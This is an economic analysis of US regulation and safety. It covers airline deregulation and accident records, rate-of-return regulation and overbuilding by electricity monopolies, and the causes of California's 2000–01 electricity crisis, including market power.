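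As Rose points out, investors may see a single crash as bad luck at a careful airline, in which case they have no reason to punish it. An airline that the public caught cheating might lose far more. A small penalty for an average crash therefore doesn't show how strongly, if at all, investors punish negligence. Scheraga and Ornstein are more pessimistic in *Market forces and airline safety*. They attribute the share price movements to short-term trading and see no direct incentive for safety in them.

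### The new airlines

The critics were closer to being right about new airlines. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, estimated the chance of dying on a flight, weighting each fatal accident by the share of passengers it killed. For the trunk carriers, the risk was about one in eleven million in 1977–86, a quarter of what it had been in the early 1970s. The jet airlines that deregulation had created averaged twelve times the trunk carriers' risk in 1979–86. Barnett and Higgins calculated that these new airlines had reduced the recent improvement in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

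Almost all of that difference comes from two crashes. Higgins (1987), in a thesis also called *Airline Safety*, lists 17 new airlines that together made about 1.67 million flights. One Air Florida crash killed nearly all the passengers aboard, and one Midwest Express crash killed all of them. If the newcomers had been as safe as the established airlines, the expected number of such crashes would have been 0.16, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 percent. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the group's record. But it would be wrong to call the typical newcomer dangerous. People Express made some 523,000 flights without a passenger death, while Midwest Express had made only about 11,000 flights.

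Studies that count every accident, fatal or not, mostly find that new airlines were no less safe than established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference in safety between 25 new airlines and the established ones. William Evans found that, other things equal, new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established airlines, and suggested that regulators had watched the newcomers more closely.

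Later evidence was less favourable to new airlines. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures in 1991–95, compared with 5.1 for established ones. In 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami, and reports of poor maintenance led to the airline's suspension. Rose's 1990 study also found that airlines with less flying experience had more fatal accidents. Inexperience is probably a danger, but a regulator can address it by inspecting new airlines more often rather than keeping them out of the market.

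### Small towns and highways

When jets left a small town, a commuter airline usually took over. Commuter airlines as a group were much more dangerous than the jets, but the twenty largest, which provided most of the replacement service, were far safer than the rest. On 60 routes where commuter airlines replaced jets, the average number of intermediate stops also fell, from 0.59 to 0.30. Allowing for the fewer stops, Rose gives a risk of 0.60 deaths per million trips on the jets and 0.87 on the large commuter airlines. For driving the same routes, the risk was between 1.9 and 2.3 deaths per million trips.

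Driving affects the comparison because cheap fares led people to fly instead of drive. Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, modelled how intercity driving responded to air fares and the number of flights, and estimated that deregulation had reduced driving by 2.2 percent. Savage later compared the lives saved on the roads with the harm in the air.

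| Effect of deregulation | Estimated change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New airlines with higher accident rates | 1.3 more |
| Airlines in financial trouble | 2.5 more |
| Commuter planes in place of jets | 5 to 8 more |
| Total in the air | 9 to 12 more |
| Less driving | 200 to 300 fewer |

Savage called some of these estimates crude. The figure for financial trouble, for example, applies Rose's results to every airline that had recently been bankrupt. The road figure depends on how many new air passengers would otherwise have driven, which is hard to know. Another study estimated that about 1,700 lives were saved a year, which Rose found implausible because it implied that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. But even if Savage's road estimate were ten times too high, the lives saved on the roads would still outnumber the extra deaths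 in the air.

### Did safety regulation do the work?

Because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stayed in charge of safety after 1978, defenders of deregulation can argue that safety never depended on the Board. Commuter airlines provide the best test, because the FAA tightened their safety rules on pilots, crew training, maintenance and equipment in the same year that Congress deregulated the industry. Oster gives the number of passenger deaths per million boardings before and after these changes.

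| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next thirty | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |

The largest commuter airlines already did what the new rules required, and their safety record barely changed at first. Death rates at smaller ones fell by more than 60 percent. This pattern is what one would expect if the rules worked. The rules were not the only cause of the improvement, since commuter airlines were also replacing piston-engined planes with larger, safer turboprops. Still, safety improved a great deal while competition increased.

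The FAA's inspections of the big airlines are weaker evidence for the same argument. Between 1978 and 1985, the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 to 148, while inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that it had mostly neglected routine inspections in order to certify new airlines. Yet accident rates did not rise. Perhaps the rules and licences mattered more than the inspections, or perhaps the country was lucky. Savage doubted that anyone could ever determine how close the country had come to having more accidents.

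John Nance, who wrote a book on airline safety, had a more worrying explanation. He argued that airlines had done more than the FAA required under the Board, and that the well-trained crews and well-kept planes from those years were still protecting passengers. As that margin shrank, he expected accidents to rise. This was a reasonable concern in 1987, when there had been too few good years to rule it out. But a presidential commission found no evidence for it in 1988, and the increase he expected did not occur in the following decades.

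Better aircraft probably improved safety more than any American law did. Worldwide, airlines had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 750,000 in 1978–87, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). Arnold Barnett, whose research the article describes, found that the risk kept falling by about half every decade, and by more in the latest one. Neither the Board nor the FAA had authority over most of the world's airlines.

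The airline record shows that accident rates could keep falling without limits on competition while the FAA still regulated safety and airlines were buying better planes. Nobody tried price competition without the FAA, so its effect on safety is unknown.

### The record up to 2026

In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane flying for Continental crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. Competition may have played some part, since big airlines had handed many routes to regional companies that paid their pilots little. Congress then required co-pilots to have more flying experience, but did not restrict fares or routes. For almost sixteen years after the crash, no major US airline or regional partner had a crash that killed more than one passenger.

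That run ended on January 29, 2025, when an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on warnings. The board also criticized air traffic control for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

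None of this suggests that an airline skimped to save money. The collision fits better with another worry from the 1980s, that cheap fares would increase air traffic faster than the government could expand air traffic control. But the government already limits the number of airline flights at Reagan National, and it was also responsible for the helicopter route.

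## How did electricity monopolies work, and did they overspend on reliability?

An electric company with an exclusive franchise had no rivals, unlike the airlines that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected, which still competed for passengers and spent much of the money from high fares on half-empty flights. The electric company's regulator could in principle hold prices down to cost and still leave it enough money for spare power stations and well-maintained wires. Critics worried that such a company would build too much, because its profit depended on how much it had built.

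### The bargain

American cities did not start out with electricity monopolies. Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities* describes how Wisconsin cities welcomed new lighting, streetcar and gas companies between 1875 and 1890, even where having several companies was wasteful. During the depression that began in 1893, most of the companies raised prices and cut service, and the public came to hate them. In 1907 Wisconsin passed a law that limited utilities to "reasonable" rates and gave the state's railroad commission power to enforce the limit. New York passed a similar law the same year, and most other states followed.

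The Wisconsin legislature worried that forcing price control on existing companies might violate their property rights, so it made the system voluntary. A company that gave up its old franchise and accepted regulation got a new permit, which in most cases made it the only supplier in its area. Ranney describes this as trading the chance of large profits for security, and almost every company accepted. (Some utility executives, notably Samuel Insull of Chicago, had campaigned for state regulation themselves.)

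In return for the monopoly, the company had to serve everyone in its territory at the regulated price, including customers who were expensive to reach. Private companies operating on these terms still deliver about 70 percent of US electricity, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), a report critical of their profits. Publicly owned and cooperative utilities deliver the rest.

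The security was worth a lot to investors. A power station is expensive, lasts for decades and can't be moved. Once a company has built one, it will keep running it at any price that covers fuel and wages, so a state could cut the price to that level and leave the investors with nothing. Investors who expect this won't pay for the station. Jamison's *Rate of Return Regulation* lists the limits on the regulator's discretion among the system's advantages, because they reduce investors' risk and so make capital cheaper.

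### How regulators set the price

State commissions set prices so that the company can collect a target amount of revenue each year. They start with the rate base, the value of the company's plant and equipment after subtracting depreciation, and allow a percentage return on it. The usual formula, which appears in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the state commissioners' national association, is:

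revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Jamison applies the formula to a small utility with a rate base of $30 million. Lenders provide half the money at 10 percent interest, and shareholders provide the other half, on which the regulator allows a 14 percent return. The average return is therefore 12 percent.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Operating costs | $1.0 million |
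| Depreciation | $1.5 million |
| Income tax | $0.7 million |
| Return: 12% of $30 million | $3.6 million |
| Revenue the company may collect | $6.8 million |

Of the $3.6 million return, $1.5 million is interest and $2.1 million is profit for shareholders. The company must earn a pre-tax profit of $2.8 million to leave shareholders that amount, because it pays 25 percent, or $0.7 million, in tax. If it sells 50 million kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

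The regulator can reject some costs. In some states, a new plant enters the rate base only if the decision to build it was prudent and the plant is "used and useful". If a company has built more lines than a neighbourhood needs, the regulator can leave some of them out of the rate base.

Regulators also don't guarantee the return they authorise. They usually base prices on one year's costs and leave them in place until the next rate case, the formal proceeding for setting new ones. Shareholders earn less than the authorised return if costs rise in the meantime, and more if costs fall. Fuel is an exception in many states, where commissions have let utilities pass changes in its price on to customers since the 1960s and 1970s.

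### What return is fair?

The leading case on fair returns concerned natural gas, but electricity regulators rely on it too. In 1942 the Federal Power Commission ordered the Hope Natural Gas Company to cut its prices. Hope wanted a return of at least 8 percent on $66 million, its estimate of what its property would cost to rebuild. The Commission instead allowed 6.5 percent on a rate base of $33.7 million, which it derived from the property's original cost. The order cut Hope's annual income from at least $5.8 million to about $2.2 million.

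The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1944 in *Power Comm'n v. Hope Gas Co*. The majority rejected the idea that prices must give a return on the "fair value" of a company's property. The value of a business depends on the prices it can charge, so prices can't be based on that value. The Court cared about "the result reached not the method employed". It said shareholders should earn about what they could get from "other enterprises having corresponding risks", and the company should be able to maintain its credit and attract capital.

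Hope was an easy case because the company had kept its property in good order and asked for no rate increase, even though it would have earned only 3.27 percent a year from 1937 to 1940 on the rate base it wanted. But the Court gave regulators no formula for harder cases, and shareholders, unlike lenders, have no contract that states their return.

Many regulators estimate the return shareholders require with the capital asset pricing model, which adds a premium for risk to the interest rate on government bonds. The risk premium is the extra return investors expect from the stock market multiplied by beta, a measure of how closely the company's shares follow the market. If bonds pay 4 percent, the market premium is 5 percent and beta is 0.6, shareholders require 7 percent. If the market premium is instead 6.7 percent and beta is 0.9, they require about 10 percent. A utility's witnesses will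 argue for the higher numbers and a consumer group's witnesses for the lower ones.

Regulators also look at what other utilities earn. This is circular in the way the Court objected to in *Hope*, because other regulators set those returns. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, point out that allowed returns change very slowly when every commission looks at what the others allow.

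### Why a regulated company might build too much

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, worked out what a monopoly would do if a regulator limited its rate of return. They applied the theory to telephone and telegraph companies, and economists soon applied it to electric utilities.

Suppose the regulator allows a 10 percent return and investors would accept 7 percent. An extra $100 million of plant lets the company collect another $10 million a year. The capital costs $7 million a year, and shareholders gain the remaining $3 million. If the company instead spends another $10 million on fuel or wages, customers repay the $10 million and shareholders gain nothing.

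The company may therefore prefer an expensive plant that saves a little fuel to a cheap one that burns more. The example below compares two plants that produce the same power, and leaves out depreciation and tax.

| | Cheap plant | Expensive plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $100 million | $200 million |
| Fuel per year | $20 million | $15 million |
| True cost per year, with capital at 7% | $27 million | $29 million |
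| Customers pay per year, with a 10% return | $30 million | $35 million |
| Extra profit per year | $3 million | $6 million |

Customers pay $5 million more a year for the expensive plant. Shareholders get $3 million of this, and the other $2 million is wasted.

In symbols, let *K* be capital, *L* labour, *w* the wage, *r* the cost of capital and *s* the allowed return, with *s* greater than *r*. The company's revenue *R* depends on how much capital and labour it uses. It maximises

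profit = *R* − *wL* − *rK*

and the regulator requires that

(*R* − *wL*) / *K* ≤ *s*.

When the limit binds, *R* − *wL* equals *sK*, so profit is simply (*s* − *r*)*K*. The company can increase its profit only by increasing *K*. Solving the problem in the standard way, with λ for the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it collect one more dollar, shows that it adds capital until the last dollar brings in only

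*r* − λ(*s* − *r*) / (1 − λ)

a year. This is less than *r*, because λ lies between 0 and 1. With *r* at 7 percent, *s* at 10 percent and λ at 0.4, it comes to 5 percent. The company still hires labour until the last worker brings in exactly the wage. It therefore chooses its equipment as if capital cost 5 percent, although the true cost is 7 percent.

*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes from City, University of London, explains that cutting the allowed return towards the cost of capital increases the distortion in the original model, though many people expect it to do the reverse. A company with $10 million left after paying its workers needs $100 million of capital to justify that income at an allowed return of 10 percent, but $125 million at 8 percent. When the allowed return equals the cost of capital, the company has no reason to prefer any mix of inputs, including the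 cheapest. According to the notes, and contrary to a common claim, a regulated company need not produce more than an unregulated monopoly would, because it may use more capital but less labour.

In the Averch-Johnson model, a company runs its plant well but buys too much of it. This differs from ordinary waste, such as overpaying managers or keeping idle staff, which gains shareholders nothing. They tolerate such waste because customers cover the cost and the regulator can't easily see how hard managers are trying. Gold plating, which means paying too much for equipment or buying useless equipment, has elements of both.

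The delay between rate cases helps with both problems. While prices stay fixed, the company keeps whatever it saves, and it earns nothing on a new plant until the next case. Regulators can also audit large projects before approving them.

### Did it happen?

Economists began testing the theory on electric companies in the mid-1970s. Several early studies supported it, including one that found that costs rose as the allowed return approached the cost of capital, which the original model predicts. Other studies found no effect.

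Nearly all of the tests used the return that companies actually earned, when they should have used the return that regulators allowed. Rothwell and Eastman (1986), in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, showed that after 1974 companies had earned less than regulators allowed, and that using the earned return biased the tests towards finding the effect.

They also compared allowed returns with what investors required, using a measure based on share prices. From 1973 to 1978 the allowed return was higher, by between 0.4 and 2 percentage points. By 1979 the gap had almost vanished, and in 1981 the allowed return was 1.8 points too low. A company in that position loses money for its shareholders on every new plant, so it should want to build as little as possible. (A measure based on company accounts still showed a surplus, so the conclusion depends on how one estimates the cost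 of capital.)

The model also simplifies how regulators behave. According to *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a 1987 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, the model implicitly assumes that regulators act in response to the rate of return. But Paul Joskow had argued in 1974 that regulators cared more about avoiding increases in customers' bills. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that economists have generally viewed the evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect as quite weak, partly because many studies used small samples or compared different companies instead of following each one over time.

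The best recent evidence comes from Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, who used about 3,500 electricity and gas rate cases from 1980 to 2022. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies and states. In their March 2025 version, an extra percentage point of allowed return on equity was associated with 3 to 4 percent more capital. The final version, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in July 2026, gives a range of 2 to 4 percent. Operating costs showed no clear increase, as one would expect if companies were responding to the profit on capital.

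This finding doesn't quite fit the 1962 model, in which capital falls as the allowed return rises. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that capital rises with the return, which supports the simpler idea that companies build more when building pays better. That idea is probably closer to how utilities behave, since real regulators approve projects and set prices in advance rather than continuously adjusting revenue to the size of the rate base. The early tests and the new study therefore can't simply be combined as evidence for one theory.

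There are other reasons for caution. A regulator that wanted more construction might have raised the allowed return to pay for it, in which case the planned investment caused the higher return. Some of the extra capital may also have already existed and only been moved onto the regulated company's books.

### Too much profit or too much plant?

The excess returns cost customers much more than the extra construction. In the central estimate of the 2025 version, allowed returns on equity over the past three decades were generally 2 to 5 percentage points above what shareholders required. Customers paid an extra $6.2 billion a year on the capital that companies had, or $7.2 billion including the effect of the investment that the high returns encouraged. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis therefore call the Averch-Johnson distortion largely "second order". Electricity accounted for more than four-fifths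 of the total, and that portion equaled roughly 3 percent of what private utilities' customers paid for power in 2019.

In 2022 the same economists put the excess at $2 billion to $20 billion a year, and by 2025 they had narrowed the range to $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the return shareholders require. With assumptions at the high end of what the industry has used, the gap is only 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Those assumptions also imply that returns in the 1980s were far too low, which Dunkle Werner and Jarvis consider implausible because companies kept investing. But Rothwell and Eastman found that returns were too low in 1980 and 1981, and a company with a duty to serve customers and half-built power stations can't easily stop investing.

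Part of the gap seems to come from how rate cases work. Allowed returns rise quickly when interest rates rise but fall slowly when rates fall. Utilities can usually choose when to ask for a new case, and they wait longer when the current return suits them. The gap was about 0.14 percentage points wider for each additional year between cases. Commissions allowed about 0.3 points less when a case was fully litigated than when it was settled. They also rounded allowed returns to whole numbers surprisingly often, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

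A high return might still be worth paying if it made the grid more reliable. Over the past three decades, British regulators have allowed returns up to 4 percentage points lower than American regulators have, and British companies still attracted enough investment. The two countries' utilities differ in many ways, so this doesn't establish the right return for American utilities, but it makes it hard to argue that investors would have refused to fund the American grid at a lower return.

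### How much spare capacity is worth paying for?

Electricity is expensive to store, so a power system needs enough plants to meet peak demand, plus some spare capacity in case plants break down or the weather is unusually hot or cold. The reserve margin is this spare capacity as a percentage of peak demand. A system with peak demand of 10,000 megawatts and capacity of 11,500 megawatts has a reserve margin of 15 percent.

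American planners have traditionally aimed for enough capacity that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day in ten years. Engineers adopted this rule of thumb around the middle of the twentieth century without first working out what customers would pay for it. Economists judge the standard using the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity. Estimates range from a few thousand dollars per megawatt-hour for many households to tens of thousands for some businesses. The small utility in Jamison's example would charge $136 per megawatt-hour.

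An example shows how quickly reliability becomes expensive. Suppose demand peaks at 1,000 megawatts for four hours on 20 days a year, with no risk of a shortage at other times. Each plant produces 100 megawatts, costs $10 million a year and is out of service on 5 percent of days, independently of the others.

| Plants | Reserve margin | Shortage days in ten years | Power not supplied per year | Cost of the last plant per megawatt-hour it saves |
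|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 80 | 4,000 MWh | – |
| 11 | 10% | 20 | 950 MWh | $3,300 |
| 12 | 20% | 4 | 176 MWh | $13,000 |
| 13 | 30% | 0.6 | 27 MWh | $67,000 |
| 14 | 40% | 0.1 | 4 MWh | $420,000 |

If customers value lost power at $20,000 per megawatt-hour, they should want the twelfth plant but not the thirteenth, which costs $10 million a year and prevents about $3 million of harm. The one-day-in-ten-years standard requires the thirteenth plant anyway, even though customers would be better off without it and with four shortage days a decade.

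If the system sold 5 million megawatt-hours a year at $136 each, the $7 million difference would mean customers were overpaying by only about 1 percent. The example leaves out the best argument for a strict standard, which is that plants do not fail independently. A severe cold snap can freeze several at once, when people most need heat, and a long winter outage does far more harm per hour than a short one in spring. On the other hand, when operators see a shortage coming, they can rotate outages among neighbourhoods so that each loses power for only an hour or two. The standard is probably stricter than most customers would choose, but it adds fairly little to their bills.

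Large systems need proportionally less spare capacity than the one in the example, because breakdowns average out across hundreds of plants. Neighbouring utilities can get the same benefit by connecting their grids and sharing reserves, without merging or having a monopoly.

American utilities at one point built far more than even the strict standard required. Until the early 1970s, demand had grown by about 7 percent a year, and companies ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, and by the early 1980s the national reserve margin was above 30 percent. Bad forecasts are enough to explain most of the excess. The Averch-Johnson effect fits only part of the timing, because companies ordered many of the plants while allowed returns were above the cost of capital but finished a lot of them after that incentive had disappeared. The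 monopoly did determine who paid for the mistake. Regulators refused to let some companies recover the full cost of unneeded or badly managed plants, but customers paid for much of the rest.

### The blackout of 1965

Spare power stations did not prevent the worst failure of the monopoly era. On the evening of November 9, 1965, a protective device at a hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls, Ontario, disconnected a transmission line. Engineers had set it to trip well below the load the line could safely carry. The power shifted onto four parallel lines, which tripped within seconds, and then surged south into New York. Generators and lines across the region shut down to protect themselves. Within minutes, about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power, some for 13 hours.

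The region had enough generating capacity that evening. The companies had connected their networks to share reserves, which made each network more reliable in ordinary conditions but also let a fault in one spread to the others. Each company had a monopoly in its own territory, and no one was responsible for the whole system.

The utilities responded by forming regional councils to coordinate planning and operations. In 1968, while Congress was considering giving the federal government power over reliability, they set up the National Electric Reliability Council. It wrote rules for the companies that shared the grid, but compliance was voluntary until Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005. A single regulated company, Consolidated Edison, supplied nearly all of New York City's electricity, but lightning strikes and operators' mistakes still blacked out the city for about a day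 in July 1977.

### Power stations and local wires

Most outages have causes other than a shortage of power stations. In the example with 13 plants, the average customer would lose less than two minutes of power a year for lack of generation. In recent years, American customers have lost about two hours a year, not counting major storms, mostly because of trees, animals, weather and worn-out equipment on local lines. Doubling a utility's reserve margin would hardly change how long these customers go without power.

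So a monopoly could spend too much on generation and too little on local wires at the same time, and the revenue formula gives some reason to expect this. Trimming trees is an operating cost, so it earns no return, and between rate cases every dollar a company saves on it is a dollar of profit. Replacing a line adds to the rate base, but a company may put off the work if it doubts that a future commission will let it recover the money. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite research by Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu on how problems like this can discourage utilities from investing in the grid.

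Their own results point in the other direction. An extra percentage point of allowed return was associated with about 3 percent more capital in local distribution, and also with higher operating spending there. Their estimate for power stations was larger, at 11 percent, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Higher returns therefore seem to have led companies to spend more on local wires, but the study didn't measure outages, so it doesn't show whether the extra spending reduced them.

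Some states have tried to encourage this spending directly by letting utilities add a surcharge for replacing old equipment without waiting for a full rate case, as Pennsylvania does with its distribution charge. According to NARUC's manual, this speeds up necessary work, but guaranteeing that companies recover their costs weakens their incentive to control them and can lead companies to build more than they otherwise would. A regulator who wants fewer outages could instead tie part of a company's profit to how long its customers go without power.

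### Returns and data centres

Allowed returns became a political issue again as electricity bills rose. In its January 2025 report, the American Economic Liberties Project called on regulators to set the allowed return equal to the cost of capital. That would end the transfer from customers to shareholders, but regulators would have to estimate the cost of capital correctly. If they set the return too low, companies would have a reason to neglect the grid.

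California's regulators considered the same question later that year. Opponents of higher returns submitted *Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck 2019), a study of why utilities' returns had stayed high while interest rates fell. It suggested that regulators were reluctant to set returns below 10 percent, whatever the financial evidence. Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest utility, asked for 11.3 percent, but in December 2025 the commission cut the company's return from 10.28 to 9.98 percent.

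Data centres have revived the older worry about building too many power stations. Also in December 2025, Georgia's commission allowed Georgia Power, the state's largest electric company, to add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, mostly to serve data centres. Construction would cost at least $16 billion. The commission's staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the following decades, including financing costs and the company's profit.

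Georgia Power may be right about demand, in which case the state will need the plants. But the company earns a return on them as long as they stay in the rate base, so it loses much less than its customers if the data centres never arrive. The utilities of the 1970s were in the same position when they assumed demand would keep growing by 7 percent a year.

Regulators can reduce this risk by making the new customers commit their own money. In July 2025 Ohio's commission required new data centres in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, for up to 12 years, whether or not they used it. AEP Ohio owns wires rather than power stations, but it faced the same uncertainty about how much to build. After the rule took effect, developers' requests fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000.

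## Did opening power markets cause the blackouts in California and Texas?

In the 1990s some states stopped relying on regulated monopolies to build power plants. They let independent companies own the plants and compete to sell power, while the local wires remained a monopoly. This change was called restructuring. A company that built too many plants would now lose its own money instead of its customers'. But the company required to serve a city might no longer own the plants it needed.

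California opened its market in 1998, and by early 2001 it had rolling blackouts, in which operators cut off one group of customers after another. Texas opened most of its retail market in 2002. During a freeze in February 2021, more than 4.5 million Texans lost power and at least 210 people died.

California's restructuring law combined rules that other restructured states avoided, and that combination helped turn a regional power shortage into a financial collapse and blackouts. The case that opening the market caused the Texas blackouts is weaker, because regulated utilities in neighbouring regions had many of the same equipment failures.

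### California's new rules

In 1996 Californians paid 75 percent more for electricity than the average in the ten other western states. *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen 2001), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, attributes part of the difference to cheap hydropower elsewhere. It also blames regulation, which had encouraged California's utilities to build too many plants and forced them to buy wind and other alternative energy at about three times the cost of their other supplies. Because the West had so much spare capacity, legislators expected competition to lower prices.

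The 1996 law applied to three private utilities that served almost three-quarters of the state's electricity users. They had to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants, but they sold all of them, mostly to five out-of-state companies. They kept their nuclear and hydroelectric stations.

The utilities then had to use new auctions to buy the power they no longer produced, mostly one day before they needed it. For each hour, the auction accepted the cheapest offers first and paid every seller the price of the most expensive offer accepted. At the last minute, a separate grid operator bought whatever power was still missing. State regulators discouraged long-term contracts because they feared the utilities would use such contracts to keep control of the independent producers. As a result, the utilities bought about half of their power at short notice, compared with 10 to 20 percent in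 the restructured markets of New England and the mid-Atlantic states.

The law also froze retail prices until 2002, or until a utility had recovered its "stranded costs", meaning old investments and contracts that were too expensive for a competitive market. The frozen price included about $60 per megawatt-hour for generation. Legislators expected wholesale power to cost about $30, so the utilities could use the difference to pay off the stranded costs. But if the wholesale price rose above $60, the utilities would lose money on every unit they bought, and they still had a legal duty to serve everyone.

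### From shortage to blackouts

Generating capacity in the West barely changed between 1995 and 1999, while demand kept growing. Farmer and colleagues doubt that restructuring was the main reason California built so little, because neighbouring states that had kept regulation did not build much either.

In 2000, a hot summer raised demand and low river levels reduced hydropower across the region. California's total demand that August and September was only 6 percent higher than a year earlier, but its imports fell by almost half, so the state's own fossil-fuel plants had to produce 76 percent more. Their costs also rose, because natural gas became much more expensive and the price of a permit to emit a pound of nitrogen oxides in the Los Angeles area went from $1 or $2 to about $35.

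From June, wholesale prices stayed above the frozen retail price. San Diego's utility had already recovered its stranded costs, so its customers paid the market price, which was three times the previous summer's. A doubling of the retail price reduced their demand by 2 to 8 percent, depending on the hour. The legislature froze San Diego's prices again in September. Customers of the other two utilities still paid the frozen price, so they had no such reason to save power, and the utilities borrowed to cover the difference.

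By December, prices in northern California averaged about $300 per megawatt-hour. Suppliers had begun to doubt that the utilities would pay, which made the shortage worse. Sweeney, in *Through Crisis*, gives the example of a generator that spends $77 to produce a megawatt-hour and thinks it has a 70 percent chance of being paid. It has to ask for $110 to break even on average. Some small producers could not afford to keep running without payment and shut down.

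In January 2001 California's two largest utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, defaulted on their power bills. The main auction closed, the state government started buying electricity for the utilities, and the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts several times. In March, blackouts across the state cut power to about 5 percent of households and businesses for less than two hours. Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt in April.

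These blackouts came in winter and early spring, when Californians use much less electricity than in summer, so a lack of power stations alone can't explain them. Unplanned outages idled about a tenth of the state's capacity that winter, partly because old gas plants had run hard all summer and missed their usual autumn maintenance. By June 2001 the crisis was mostly over. Demand had fallen, new plants were opening, gas was getting cheaper, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power prices, had limited them throughout the West.

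### How much of the price was market power?

A company has market power if it can raise the price by selling less. Electricity markets are unusually vulnerable to this because electricity is expensive to store and most customers don't see the price change from hour to hour. When nearly every plant is running, a small cut in supply can raise the price a lot.

Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, give an example based on conditions in June 2000, with a competitive price of $60 per megawatt-hour. A company that owns 3,000 megawatts of plants shuts down half of its capacity while its competitors behave as usual.

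| Effect on the company, per hour | Busy hour: price rises by $36 | Quieter hour: price rises by $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit given up on the idle half | $11,250 | $7,500 |
| Extra revenue from the other half | $54,000 | $4,500 |
| Change in profit | $42,750 gain | $3,000 loss |

The company can profit from withholding power without any agreement with its competitors, but it has no reason to withhold if it has already sold its output at a fixed price. Joskow and Kahn found that Duke, which seemed to have sold most of its output this way, showed no sign of withholding power that summer, although other large sellers did.

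They also estimated what a competitive market would have charged, given the actual demand, imports, fuel prices and permit prices.

| Month in 2000 | Average price per megawatt-hour | Estimated competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| June | $120 | $67 |
| July | $106 | $63 |
| August | $166 | $105 |
| September | $115 | $89 |

Southern California Edison, which had been buying at these prices, commissioned the research. But Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, reached a similar result with more detailed data. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 21 percent of the increase to higher production costs, 20 percent to the extra profit that cheaper plants would have earned even in a competitive market, and the remaining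 59 percent, about $4 billion, to market power.

Critics objected to comparing prices with running costs. Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* points out that a price equal to running costs would never pay for building a plant, so a higher price doesn't prove that anyone abused market power. In a real shortage, even a competitive price should rise well above running costs. Joskow and Kahn tested this explanation by checking whether the plants were running. In hours when nearly every plant should have been profitable, many in southern California produced much less than they could have, and neither normal breakdowns nor the need for reserves explained the shortfall. Some of these old plants may have broken down unusually often, which would make withholding look more common than it was. But breakdowns are less likely to explain why the company with little to gain from withholding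 didn't have the same shortfall.

Buyers may have behaved strategically too. GAO had also concluded that sellers used market power, but Knowledge Problem's *The Well-beaten Dead Horse in California* faults it for ignoring the buyers' possible strategy. The utilities had a reason to understate their needs in the day-ahead auction and buy the rest at the last minute, since this could hold down the auction price.

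Sweeney puts more of the blame on low hydropower and on the state, which left the utilities unable to pay their suppliers. The payment problem became serious only in late 2000, so it can't explain the high prices in June. Drought and market power are compatible explanations, because the fall in imports gave sellers many more hours in which withholding power was profitable. Borenstein and colleagues found that sellers' percentage markups depended on how heavily the state relied on its own fossil-fuel plants, and that this relationship hardly changed between 1998 and 2000. They found almost no market power in the low-demand months from December to April.

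Their data end in October 2000, before the rolling blackouts. The 59 percent figure therefore helps explain how the utilities ran out of money, but it doesn't measure how much market power contributed to the blackouts.

FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) took a similar view of the whole crisis. It reported extensive manipulation by Enron and other companies, but considered the shortage and bad market design the root causes. It also reported manipulation in the gas market. According to FERC, a single company, Reliant, traded so heavily at one delivery point in December 2000 that it raised the price of gas there by about $8.54 per million British thermal units. That also made electricity more expensive.

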